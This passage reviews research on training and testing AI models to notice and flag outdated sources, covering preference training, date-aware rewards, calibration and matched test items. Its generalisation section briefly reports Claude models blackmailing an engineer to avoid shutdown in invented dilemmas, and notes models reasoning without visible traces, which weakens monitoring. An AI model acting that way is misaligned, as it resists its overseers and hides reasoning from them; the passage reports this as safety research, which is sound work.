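The planner needs an assistant that questions the 2016 register entry without being asked. Prompts give only limited help. When Cattan and colleagues told models why their sources disagreed, answers improved least where the cause was outdated information. Training does more because it adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the desired answers more likely.

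Several research groups have trained models, or parts of the systems around them, on conflicting or dated evidence. They rewarded the right answer, the right passage or, in one case, a correct statement of where the answer came from. None rewarded a model for telling the user that its sources differ in age.

### Training on conflicting evidence

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPO*, trained two small chat models to decide when to rely on retrieved text. They first recorded each model's answer to a question without documents, then gave it four documents. If one of the four contradicted the model's answer, the model was supposed to follow that document, but if none of them answered the question, it was supposed to ignore them and answer from memory.

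Their example happens to be about time. The model originally learned that Joe Biden was the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US election, but a document reports that he has withdrawn, so the trained model should answer Kamala Harris. The table shows how often the models responded as Zhang and colleagues wanted on their main test.

| Model | Followed the contradicting document | Ignored irrelevant documents |
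|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B, before training | 43.5% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2-7B, after training | 80.6% | 38.8% |
| Llama2-13B, before training | 52.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama2-13B, after training | 76.1% | 44.6% |

These gains are large, but the middle column is the wrong measure for old sources. Some of the contradicting documents contained a false answer that GPT-4 had invented, and the training rewarded the model for following them anyway. A model trained this way would probably follow an outdated document over its own correct memory more often, which is the failure Ahmed and colleagues measured.

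The preferred answers open with a stock phrase about their source, such as "Based on supplemental knowledge and my own understanding". In two of the three kinds of training example, the rejected answer opens with the wrong phrase, so the method rewards the model for accurately stating where its answer came from. But the phrase doesn't indicate that the document and the model's memory disagreed, and the method doesn't use dates.

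In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and trained small add-ons that increased its size by 0.3%. The add-ons calculate three numbers: how well a document matches the question's topic, how consistent its facts are, and how likely the model is to answer correctly without the document. The model receives these numbers as extra input, which steers its answer. Misleading documents overrode the model's own answer 29.3 percentage points less often than with an ordinary prompt.

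The conflict detector was trained on Wikidata facts, each paired with a paraphrase, an unrelated sentence and a contradiction. That data does not distinguish statements that used to be true from statements that never were. The three numbers also go to the model, not the user.

*ConflictRAG* handles conflicts before the model writes its answer. A small classifier looks for them and passes selected cases to a language model. Together they detected conflicts with 90.8% accuracy, and the classifier cut the cost of language-model calls by 62%.

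*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to a flag. A language model compares the retrieved passages, and the system shows any conflict as a warning beside the answer. The system also compares each new passage with similar ones already in the collection, and the user has to resolve any conflict before the passage is added. But the surrounding software produces the warning, and the answering model hasn't been trained to take it into account, so the planner could read "This building is a warehouse" next to a notice that two sources disagree.

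### Rewards for evidence from the right period

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earned a higher reward more likely. The simplest reward for questions about time is a point for each right answer. *Memory-T1* (2025), a paper on assistants that remember many past conversations, reports that training on answer accuracy alone does not teach a model to reason effectively about time. It adds a reward for using the right conversations and another for evidence whose date fits the question. *TKG-Thinker* (2026) fine-tunes a model on examples and then uses reinforcement learning to teach it search commands that filter by date, such as a search for facts before a certain date or between two dates.

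The most detailed reward for dates comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*. They trained a small program that picks passages for a language model to read. For each question it sees 20 passages, picks them one at a time and decides when to stop. The reward is:

`reward = sufficiency + 0.2 × date match + 0.2 × coverage − 0.3 × (passages chosen ÷ 10)`

Sufficiency is 1 if the chosen passages support every part of the answer, and 0 otherwise. Date match is the average of the passages' scores, where a passage scores 1 if its period overlaps the question's, −1 if it doesn't and 0 if it has no date. Coverage is the share of the question's periods that the chosen passages at least partly cover.

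Some questions have no supporting passage among the 20. On these questions, the program earns 1.2 if it chooses nothing, because it gets full marks for sufficiency and coverage. If it chooses one passage from the wrong period, it earns −0.23.

On 665 test questions of this kind, the program correctly chose nothing 80.9% of the time. It wrongly chose nothing for 2.4% of the questions that did have an answer. On the main test, 0.6% of the passages it picked came from the wrong period, compared with 10.7% for the best rival method. When Chen and colleagues removed the date information and the rewards for dates, the rate of correctly choosing nothing fell from 80.9% to 0.8%. Training can therefore make a component depend heavily on dates, provided it receives them and the reward takes them into account.

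The same reward would discourage flagging. If the system reads the register entry as covering only 2016, choosing it for a question about 2026 would lose points. The program would tend to drop the entry, removing evidence needed for a flag. Chen and colleagues also scored only the choice of passages, not the answers a model would write from them.

### A proposal for training data

The rest of this section describes how training could target the flag itself. It is a proposal, with no experimental results behind it.

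The training data would consist of facts for which someone has checked when they were true. The main examples would show the model the same evidence on two evaluation dates, as in the test by Ahmed and colleagues. Other examples would include sources that are old but still correct, undated, or misleadingly dated.

| What the model receives | Preferred answer | Bad habit it discourages |
|---|---|---|
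| A 2015 guide to the *Chevron* doctrine, question asked in January 2024 | Judges defer to agencies, with no warning | Doubting every old source |
| The same guide, question asked in January 2025 | The doctrine ended in 2024, after the guide appeared | Repeating the source |
| The 2016 register entry, question about the street | The street, with no warning | Flagging by age alone |
| The undated nursery page | Possibly a nursery, but the page has no date | Treating undated pages as current |
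| A page dated 2026 that reprints "register data from 2016" | The listing dates from 2016 | Trusting the newest date |

The two evaluation dates in a pair should be close together. If the training data always put the earlier date a year after the source and the later one 20 years after, a model could succeed by calling everything older than a decade stale. In the *Chevron* pair, the guide is nine years old in one case and ten in the other, so its age is almost no help in telling them apart. Across the collection, the boundaries should fall in many different years, or the model could learn to give a warning for any question asked after 2024.

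Pairs also help prevent a likely shortcut, reacting to words like "outdated" or "former" instead of comparing dates. Both examples in a pair contain the same document, so its wording alone can't determine the answer. The collection should also include documents where these words mislead, such as last month's advice on replacing outdated wiring or an old guideline headed "most current". Matched test items, like those in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, could show whether a model still relies on the shortcut.

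Reading the model's written reasoning would be a weaker check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore react to a word without mentioning it.

The preferred answer has to depend on what the model could know. Llama 3.1, for example, can't have learned about the 2024 ruling that ended *Chevron*. Training it to announce that ruling whenever the date is 2025 would reward it for reporting changes it has no evidence for. The developer should first ask the model each question without documents, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the model doesn't know about the change, the preferred answer should give the guide's position and its year, and say that the model can't confirm the position still holds.

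Without documents, the 12 models that Ahmed and colleagues tested did almost perfectly on medical advice that had changed years before. They did less well on recent changes, where Claude Opus 4.5 got 87% right and Qwen 2.5 7B got 61%. Training data made only from famous old reversals would teach a model to rely on its memory every time.

Training items with misleading dates need similar care. The reprinted register data is a fair item because the page mentions 2016. If a page has the wrong date and nothing contradicts it, nobody could spot the error, and training on it would only teach the model to doubt dates at random.

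Building such a collection would be slow. Ahmed and colleagues tried to automatically archive the official pages behind their 87 medical items, but they got 39 because the other sites blocked the program or were unavailable. Facts without official dates, such as tenancies, would take longer.

A model might also absorb the old facts while learning to doubt them. Zhang and colleagues checked for this after training two models on contradictory and invented answers. Without documents, the models gave one of those answers less than 5% of the time, which is reassuring, though both models were small.

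### Learning from pairs of answers

One way to use this data is to show the model two answers to the same question and train it to prefer the better one. Zhang and colleagues did this with a common method called Direct Preference Optimization. It minimises this quantity for each pair:

`loss = −ln σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))`

An answer's gain is how much its log-probability has risen since training began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly preferences count. At the start both gains are 0, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, gains of 10 for the preferred answer and −10 for the rejected one raise σ to 0.88 and lower the loss to 0.13.

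For the planner's question about the building's use, the preferred answer would identify the 2016 listing and explain how its age affects the conclusion. The rejected answer would call the building a warehouse and advise checking important details. For the question about the street, the preferred answer would give only the address, and the rejected one would add a warning about the register's age. Without pairs like the one about the street, the model would probably learn to flag everything.

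If the preferred answers are usually longer than the rejected ones, the model can learn to favour long answers. This happened with the data that Zhang and colleagues first built. After training on it, Baichuan2-7B followed contradicting documents 54.5% of the time, compared with 80.6% when the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths. A flag adds a sentence or two to the preferred answer, so the same problem could arise here. The rejected answers should therefore be padded to a similar length with vague disclaimers or irrelevant caution.

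The mix of pairs also matters. Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio between pairs that taught the model to use documents and pairs that taught it to ignore them. The model favored whichever behavior had more pairs, and a one-to-one ratio worked best. An even mix could be a mistake when training a model to flag age gaps, because most age gaps in practice don't matter.

### A reward for honest probabilities

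Preference pairs teach a model what a good answer looks like, but not how sure it should be. To teach that, a developer could ask the model for a probability and train it to minimize the Brier score, which is the squared error of that probability.

Take the earlier estimate that 74 of 100 ten-year-old register entries still hold. A model that says 95% for each one pays (1 − 0.95)², or 0.0025, for each of the 74 and 0.95², or 0.9025, for each of the other 26. The average is about 0.24. A model that says 74% pays 0.0676 and 0.5476, which averages about 0.19. If p is the share that still hold and q is the stated probability, then:

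`average cost = p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²`

The first term on the right does not depend on the model's answer. The second is zero only when q equals p, so reporting the honest probability always gives the lowest average loss.

The penalty has to be the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If it were the plain gap, then for an outcome that occurs 74% of the time, the average penalty would be 0.26 for saying 100% and 0.38 for saying 74%. Training on that score would produce the overconfidence that the training was meant to correct.

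In practice the training signal is weak, because the model that said 95% gets the better score on each of the 74 entries that still hold, so most examples reward overconfidence. By a rough calculation, the true difference of 0.04 in average score stands out from chance only after about 70 similar entries. A developer who already has a good estimate of the rate could remove this noise by scoring the model against 74% directly.

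The incentive to tell changeable facts from stable ones is stronger. Suppose half the questions ask for the street, which is right 95% of the time, and half for the tenant, which is right 23% of the time. A model that assigns 59% to every answer gets an average penalty of 0.24, while one that assigns 95% to streets and 23% to tenants gets 0.11. A reward on probabilities might therefore teach this distinction more readily than exact rates.

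The model could write the probability in a separate field for the software and say only "probably" in its answer to the planner. But it could then put 32% in the field and still call the building a warehouse in the answer, so the training also has to reward wording that matches the probability.

### The price of a false alarm

A separate reward for flags needs a penalty for each kind of mistake. Suppose the model loses 4 points for a missed flag and 1 for a false alarm. A flag is then worth raising when the chance that the age gap matters is above 20%, since 1 ÷ (1 + 4) is 0.2.

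In the earlier example, 400 answers cite an old source, and the age matters in 50 of them. The table compares three policies on those answers and on a training set in which the age matters half the time. The selective policy catches 80% of the age gaps that matter and raises a false alarm on about 17% of the rest.

| Policy | Total cost, 50 of 400 matter | Total cost, 200 of 400 matter |
|---|---|---|
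| Flag everything | 350 | 200 |
| Flag nothing | 200 | 800 |
| Flag selectively | 100 | 194 |

Flagging everything is the worst policy with the realistic mix, but with the balanced mix it scores almost the same as careful selection, so training would do little to teach a model to be selective. The developer should either keep the realistic mix or increase the penalty for false alarms to compensate.

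Training also requires judging whether an answer contains a proper flag. Developers usually give this job to another model, but it is hard even for people. In a study by Ahmed and colleagues, two PhD students sorted 200 answers into current, outdated and unclear, and initially agreed on 76%. A grader would probably do better with specific checks, such as whether the answer identifies the old source, gives its date and explains what difference its age makes.

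### Whether the habit would carry over

A model could pass all of this and still behave well only with business registers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Anthropic with a different behaviour. Some Claude models misbehaved in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

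When the example answers also explained the reasons for behaving well, the misbehaviour rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%, but training on these near-copies of the test didn't improve results on separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution.

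For ageing sources, this suggests that the example answers should give reasons, such as "tenants change every few years, so a ten-year-old listing is weak evidence". It also suggests including conversations in which a user asks for advice, for instance a pharmacist who wonders whether to rely on a 2015 dosage sheet. Variety probably helps too. Kutasov and colleagues got a small improvement just by adding tool descriptions to chat examples, although the AI never needed the tools. Examples about ageing sources could cover laws, databases, photographs and long agent tasks.

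Others at Anthropic are less optimistic. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Abbood and colleagues found a similar problem with reasoning about time. The small models they trained on one test barely improved on another test of supposedly the same skill.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the researchers chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and the agents improved their methods by repeatedly checking their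 scores on those benchmarks. No such benchmark appears to exist for reporting that sources differ in age.

Another approach is to teach the principle before the behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the rules they should follow, and then on examples of the behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if their earlier documents differed. For ageing sources, the documents could explain why the date on a page differs from the period its facts describe, and what happened at Minab.

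All of this evidence on generalisation comes from ethical conduct or text. The closest result for images comes from *GeoChrono*, in which a small model learned to recognise change in satellite pictures but never had to compare a picture with a written record.

### When a stated boundary is enough

Training is expensive, so it makes sense to use it only where simpler methods fail. Large models nearly always switched to the current answer once Ahmed and colleagues told them when the old advice stopped applying. How much each method can help depends on the source.

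| Source | What a stated boundary does | What training could add |
|---|---|---|
| Law or guideline with a known end date, large model | Nearly always gives the right answer | An explanation for the user |
| The same source, small model | Often fails, so software should compare the dates | Possibly the comparison itself |
| Register entry with no known end date | Nothing, because there is no boundary to state | A judgement of how likely a change is, and a flag |
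| Undated web page | Nothing | A statement that the date is missing |

For a legal or medical assistant, a well-kept list of when each rule ends and what replaces it is probably more useful than any training described here. The list works immediately, and the developer can correct an entry in minutes, whereas a habit learned in training is hard to inspect or undo. But somebody has to maintain the list. If a replacement is missing, the list wrongly indicates that the old rule still applies, and large models would probably rely on that.

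Training could help most in the planner's case. Nobody can look up the end of an unrecorded tenancy, so the assistant has to judge whether ten years is a long time for this kind of fact. Software can supply the age and, if anyone has estimated it, the rate of change, but it can't easily tell whether the planner's question depends on the tenant or only on the street. A model has to make that judgement every time it decides whether to raise a flag.

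## How can one test whether a model does this?

Training could teach a model to judge each age gap or just to object to anything old. Either model would catch outdated sources, so a test also needs cases in which an old source is still right.

In the best worked example, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (November 2026), Shah, Kakade and Patel had models review finished answers. Each model decided whether the document cited in the answer was in force on the date of the question.

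### Four matched items

The documents are Internet standards (RFCs), whose publisher keeps an exact index of which replaced which. Shah and colleagues drew 48 replacements from it. For example, in August 2011 RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312, a document on mobile networks published a month earlier under the same title. For each replacement, the question was which document specifies the subject in the title as of a certain date. They wrote three answers to it and added a fourth from a different pair of documents.

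| Item | Document the answer cites | Date of the question | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 6312 | October 2026 | Replaced |
| Control | RFC 6342 | October 2026 | Valid |
| Date control | RFC 6312 | Before August 2011 | Valid |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one updated but did not replace | After the update | Valid |

The control tests whether the reviewer accepts a current document. The date control uses the same answer as the fault, but with an earlier date, so a reviewer that objects to old documents without comparing dates will fail it. A reviewer that objects whenever it sees a newer document on the same subject will fail the decoy.

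A pilot showed why the date control is useful. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls because it was rejecting nearly every old citation, whatever the date. After the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, it rejected only five of the controls.

For each objection, the reviewer had to choose a reason from a short list that included "replaced", "not yet published" and "misstates the content". A fault counted as caught only if the reviewer identified the cited document as replaced. This rule makes a large difference. When Claude Opus 4.5 could see both documents, it objected to 19 of the 48 controls, but never because of a date. In the pilot, when Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faults but gave the right reason for only 11.

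The last part of the design is a baseline, a simple program that looks up each cited document in a list of replacements. With a complete list, it catches all 48 faults and raises no false alarms. Given the same list, the reviewers caught 47 or 48. A test with a complete list therefore can't show whether a reviewer adds anything to the lookup.

### When the record has gaps

Shah and colleagues then deleted half the links from the list, so that it marked 24 replaced documents as "in force". The lookup misses all 24. The reviewers could still catch them, because they also had the title, date and abstract of both the old and new documents. The researchers had removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement, so the reviewers had to infer it. The table shows how many they caught.

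| What the reviewer received | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts, no record | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Texts and a record line reading "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Line reworded as "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Line headed as an unverified automated note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| Line with a warning that the record omits some replacements | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

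Every reviewer did worse with the faulty record than with no record. In 75 of the 77 misses with the "in force" wording, the reviewer passed the answer without objection. The reworded line was literally true, since the record held no replacement. It barely helped, because the omission alone was enough to suppress most of the catches.

The warning restored most of the catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. With the "in force" line, GPT-5.5 and Gemini flagged none of the 48 decoys. With the warning, they flagged 8 and 6, the same numbers as from the texts alone. Claude flagged 4 with the line and 7 with the warning, compared with 9 from the texts alone. The record was right about every decoy, so a reviewer weighing it against the texts had no reason to flag more of them. The warning seems to have made the models stop relying on the record altogether.

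Shah and colleagues also tried adding conflict between the record and the evidence to the list of reasons. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, and the other three models chose it between zero and three times. At least for Gemini, some of the failures to report a doubt came from a reply format that gave the model no way to express it. A test of flags should therefore include a way to report doubts.

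The reviewers also seemed to rely on how similar two documents looked. When the old and new titles were nearly identical, they caught 29 to 33 of 33 faults from the texts alone. When the titles differed, they caught between 2 (Gemma) and 13 (GPT-5.5) of 15. This suggests they would miss more faults when the sources are of different kinds, since a photograph of a playground looks nothing like the register entry it casts doubt on.

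The test was small. A second random deletion produced the same drop, but it shared 12 faults with the first, so the result comes from only 36 replacements. In the pilot, Claude lost one of its 11 catches when it received the faulty record. In the main run, which used mostly different faults, it lost eight of 17, so the ranking of the four models is provisional. Shah and colleagues also point out that they deleted links at random, while the gaps in real records follow patterns, such as missing recent amendments. The reviewers saw abstracts rather than whole documents, and the test covered only complete replacements. An AI assistant from Anthropic, which also makes Claude Opus 4.5, drafted the analysis plan and wrote the test software, though the answer key came from the RFC publisher and all four models got the same prompts.

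The test needs a trustworthy answer key. The researchers first tried the method on Indian rooftop-solar rules, which have no official list of replacements, and had AI build the key. People who checked it disagreed with it on 18 of 60 candidate cases, so none of the main findings rely on that attempt.

### How tests go out of date

A correct answer key can become wrong later. A benchmark from 2023 gives China as the most populous country, so it marks a model that answers "India" as wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common this is in five popular question sets. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers in July 2025, and calculated three quantities:

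- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of these questions whose stored answer no longer matches the current one.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share for which a model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is the share of a model's answers that match the current facts minus the share that match the key. A positive gap means the model is more up to date than the test.

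The table gives the drift score, and the last column, the share of all questions affected, follows from the other two.

| Question set | Questions whose answer can change | Drift score | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
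| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

The BoolQ figure is hard to believe. Its answers are all yes or no, so random guesses would match the key about half the time, and Natural Questions is the same age but has a much lower score. Errors in searching or in matching answers probably explain part of the high score. People who checked 105 of the search results judged about 90% of them accurate, so the other drift scores may also be somewhat too high.

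Even so, stale answer keys noticeably affect scores. The misleading rate for GPT-4o mini was between 17% and 24% on all five sets. Across eight models, 70% of the alignment gaps were positive. A stale key therefore tends to penalise the models that know the most recent facts, when a test of staleness should reward them.

The documents in a test also go out of date. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Qwen 2.5 7B had an alignment gap of +2.7 points without the passages and −12.2 with them, so the old passages seem to have pulled its answers back towards the old answer key.

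Putting a date in the question keeps most answers from going out of date. For example, the most populous country in 2020 will always be China. Ahmed and colleagues keep a fixed version of their test with explicit dates, so that results stay comparable, and can add newer documents separately. But a fixed test may end up in the training data of later models, which could then answer from memory. Invented facts reduce that risk, at least while they are new. Oh and colleagues used 128 invented records, such as one about a fictional company that moves its headquarters. Swapping the collection dates lowered the accuracy of the five open models by 92 to 96 percentage points, an even larger drop than on Wikipedia pages.

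Results also go out of date because developers replace the models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cites a coding test on which GPT-4o's reported score was 33.2% and GPT-5's was 74.9%, though with different prompts and tools. An old result is still evidence about the model tested, but the figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 above may not describe GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2. The only way to find out is to run the test again, which takes only about 1,200 model calls per reviewer.

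### A test for mixed sources

No existing test covers the planner's case, so the rest of this section proposes one. Nobody has run it, and all its counts are invented.

Each test case would consist of an invented building with a known history and two sources about it, one older than the other. The model would get both sources, today's date and a question, and would answer in its own words.

| What varies | Versions | Habit it exposes |
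|---|---|---|
| Whether the gap matters | "What occupies the building?" or "Which street is it on?" | Flagging by age alone |
| The dates | Present, missing or wrong | Trusting any date, or assuming one |
| The newer source | Text, database record or image | Always believing one kind of source |

This gives 2 × 3 × 3, or 18, versions of each case. The two questions use the same pair of sources, just as the fault and the date control use the same answer. In some cases, as in the decoys, the newer source should confirm the old one. A 2024 photograph would then show lorries at the warehouse's loading doors, and a warning about the 2016 register would be a false alarm.

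As with the training data, a test item with a wrong date is fair only if something in the sources contradicts that date. Test designers can copy the collection-date swap by Oh and colleagues, which changes the misleading date but leaves the page's true revision date visible. Oh and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders, to rule out a preference for whichever text comes first. When a date is missing, the best answer says so, and the grader should not demand a firm conclusion.

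A test has to vary which source is newer because a model might prefer one kind of source, and that preference can change with the task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave vision-language models an image and a text that supported different answers, then made one of the two harder to read. On arithmetic problems, five of six open models moved away from a damaged text more strongly than from a damaged image. When a chart conflicted with a written report, all six moved away from a damaged chart more strongly than from a damaged report, as did GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

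If the image were always the newer source, a model could get every answer right by always relying on the image, without reading a date. Ghosh and colleagues also labelled the inputs "Source A" and "Source B" and alternated the labels so that neither input looked like the main one. The proposed test should do the same.

*Seeing Time* found that models rely on colour, so a test that uses photographs should include each one both in its original colours and with a faded filter. The model's answer should be the same for both.

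### Five separate scores

A single mark for right or wrong would hide most of what the planner needs to know. The test would score five things:

- **Noticing:** the answer mentions that the sources describe different dates, or that a date is missing.
- **Correct reason:** the answer identifies the older source, gives its date and explains what may have changed since.
- **Changed answer:** the conclusion follows the newer source when the gap matters.
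- **Calibrated confidence:** the stated probability falls by about as much as the chance of being right.
- **False alarms:** the answer contains a warning although the gap makes no difference.

A model can notice far more errors than it can correctly explain. *Time Present and Time Past* introduces a benchmark of 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules issued between 1969 and 2025. In one task, the model must decide whether a value, document number or date in a statement about a rule has been altered. Without seeing the rules, nine models flagged 78.9% of the altered statements on average, but identified the alteration in only 18.6%. When a search supplied relevant rules, the figures rose to 94.0% and 57.8%.

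The first of those figures makes the models look better than they are, because detection counts only altered statements. A model that flagged everything would score 100%. GPT-5.2 flagged 91.8% of the altered statements without documents, but its accuracy over all statements was 58.6%. The published percentages imply that it also flagged about 77% of the correct statements. With retrieved rules, that share falls to roughly 29%.

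Whether the answer changes needs its own score, because a model can doubt a source and still follow it. The measure G from Ahmed and colleagues, which compares the same document before and after it expires, would work here too. The scoring must not penalise a model for giving a warning. On the invented records of Oh and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 at its low-effort setting seemed to lose 14 points when the collection dates were swapped, but the scoring accepted only exact matches. Of the 256 answers in the lower-scoring condition, 255 contained the newer fact, and 21 of those mentioned both the old and the new one. Some of those 21 may have been the kind of answer the planner wants.

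Calibration on its own is too weak a standard for confidence. Take register entries that were 95% accurate when clerks made them, for buildings that change use at 3% a year. About 92% of the one-year-old entries still hold, and about 70% of the ten-year-old ones. A model that gives 81% for every entry is right on average, but it has ignored age completely. Li and colleagues, in the calibration study *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, call the missing property evidence sensitivity:

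`change in confidence ≈ change in the chance of being right`

Here confidence should fall by 22 points between the two groups, but the model's doesn't change. The squared error of a model's confidence provably splits into two parts. One part comes from being too high or too low on average for a problem, and the other from failing to follow changes in the evidence. For the model that always gives 81%, the whole error is of the second kind. A Brier score combines the two parts, so the test should report the fall in confidence directly. Measuring that fall requires some cases with both a recent and an old version of the same source.

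Grading free text is the hard part. *Time Present and Time Past* had three models answer fixed yes-or-no questions about each response, took the majority answer, and used an ordinary program to calculate the score. Experts agreed with the result 94.2% of the time. The paper also gave no credit for a correct meaning attached to the wrong date, and that rule is worth using for the correct-reason score. *CLASH* (2025), a benchmark of contradictions between images and text, uses a simpler method, with "Conflicting information" as an answer option. That would not suit the planner, because a model could choose this option every time the sources differed without saying which one to believe.

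### A model that catches everything and still fails

Suppose two models each answer 200 questions. In 100 of them the age gap matters, and in the other 100 it doesn't.

| Result | Model that flags everything | Selective model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap matters: warned | 100 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Gap matters: gave the correct reason | 25 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Gap matters: followed the newer source | 40 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
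| Fall in confidence from one-year-old to ten-year-old entries (22 points is right) | 0 points | 17 points |
| Gap makes no difference: warned anyway | 100 of 100 | 9 of 100 |

On noticing alone, the model that flags everything scores 18 points higher than the selective one. But its warning appears whether or not the gap matters, so it gives the planner no information. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate gives 0 points for this model and 73 for the selective one. Qwen 2.5 32B came close to this failure in the pilot, scoring −2 points by the same subtraction using the date controls, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +92 on half the replacements.

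The table also shows why the five scores should not be averaged. The selective model missed 18 gaps that mattered and gave nine needless warnings. For a person choosing targets or drug doses, the misses may be far worse than the needless warnings, while someone looking up opening hours would probably prefer fewer interruptions.

The test also needs a lookup baseline, such as a program that warns whenever the two sources' dates are more than five years apart. Because the question about the occupant and the question about the street come with the same two sources, the program warns on both or neither, so its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate is zero. A model that scores no higher has no advantage over a program that only compares dates.

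The test would have to be fairly large. Using 50 buildings would give 900 questions, with 50 answers in each of the 18 combinations. A score of 50% based on 50 answers has a margin of error of about 14 points. That is precise enough to show that a model fails when dates are missing, but not to rank two similar models on one combination.

### What a test cannot show about real use

In the test, somebody knows which source is stale. In a real system nobody does, or they would have corrected it.

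The meaning of a good score also depends on the share of gaps that matter. In the test above, half of them do, so about 90% of the selective model's warnings (82 of 91) are worth reading. The real share is probably much lower. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a public registry of tools for AI agents, in which an automated system had judged each tool by its published description. Of 18,543 judgements in use, 747 (4.0%) rested on a description that was no longer published. If 4% of the sources behind 1,000 answers were stale in a way that mattered, the selective model would catch about 33 of the 40 and raise about 86 false alarms, so only 28% of its warnings would be worth reading.

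The registry also shows how hard stale sources are to find. Only 13 of the 747 judgements had passed their expiry date. Just over half were stale from the day the system made them, because it read an old copy of the description. A test that gives every model a correct evaluation date and an up-to-date set of files would not reproduce that fault.

A developer can estimate a live system's performance by checking a random sample of its answers against current facts, for example by phoning the buildings. Checking only the answers with a warning would reveal the false alarms but none of the misses. If 4% of answers relied on stale sources, a sample of 500 would contain about 20 such answers. If the system had flagged 12 of them, its true catch rate could be roughly 40% to 80%. Planting sources that the developer knows to be stale would give more cases, but only of the kinds of staleness someone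 had thought of.

The test also gives the model both sources, which a live system may fail to do. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends recording separately whether the search returned the latest evidence, whether it also returned obsolete evidence, and which version the model used. With such a log, a developer can tell whether to repair the search or the model. The log would not have helped at Minab, where the analyst's remarks never reached the planners. Finding that gap would have required checking which systems were connected.
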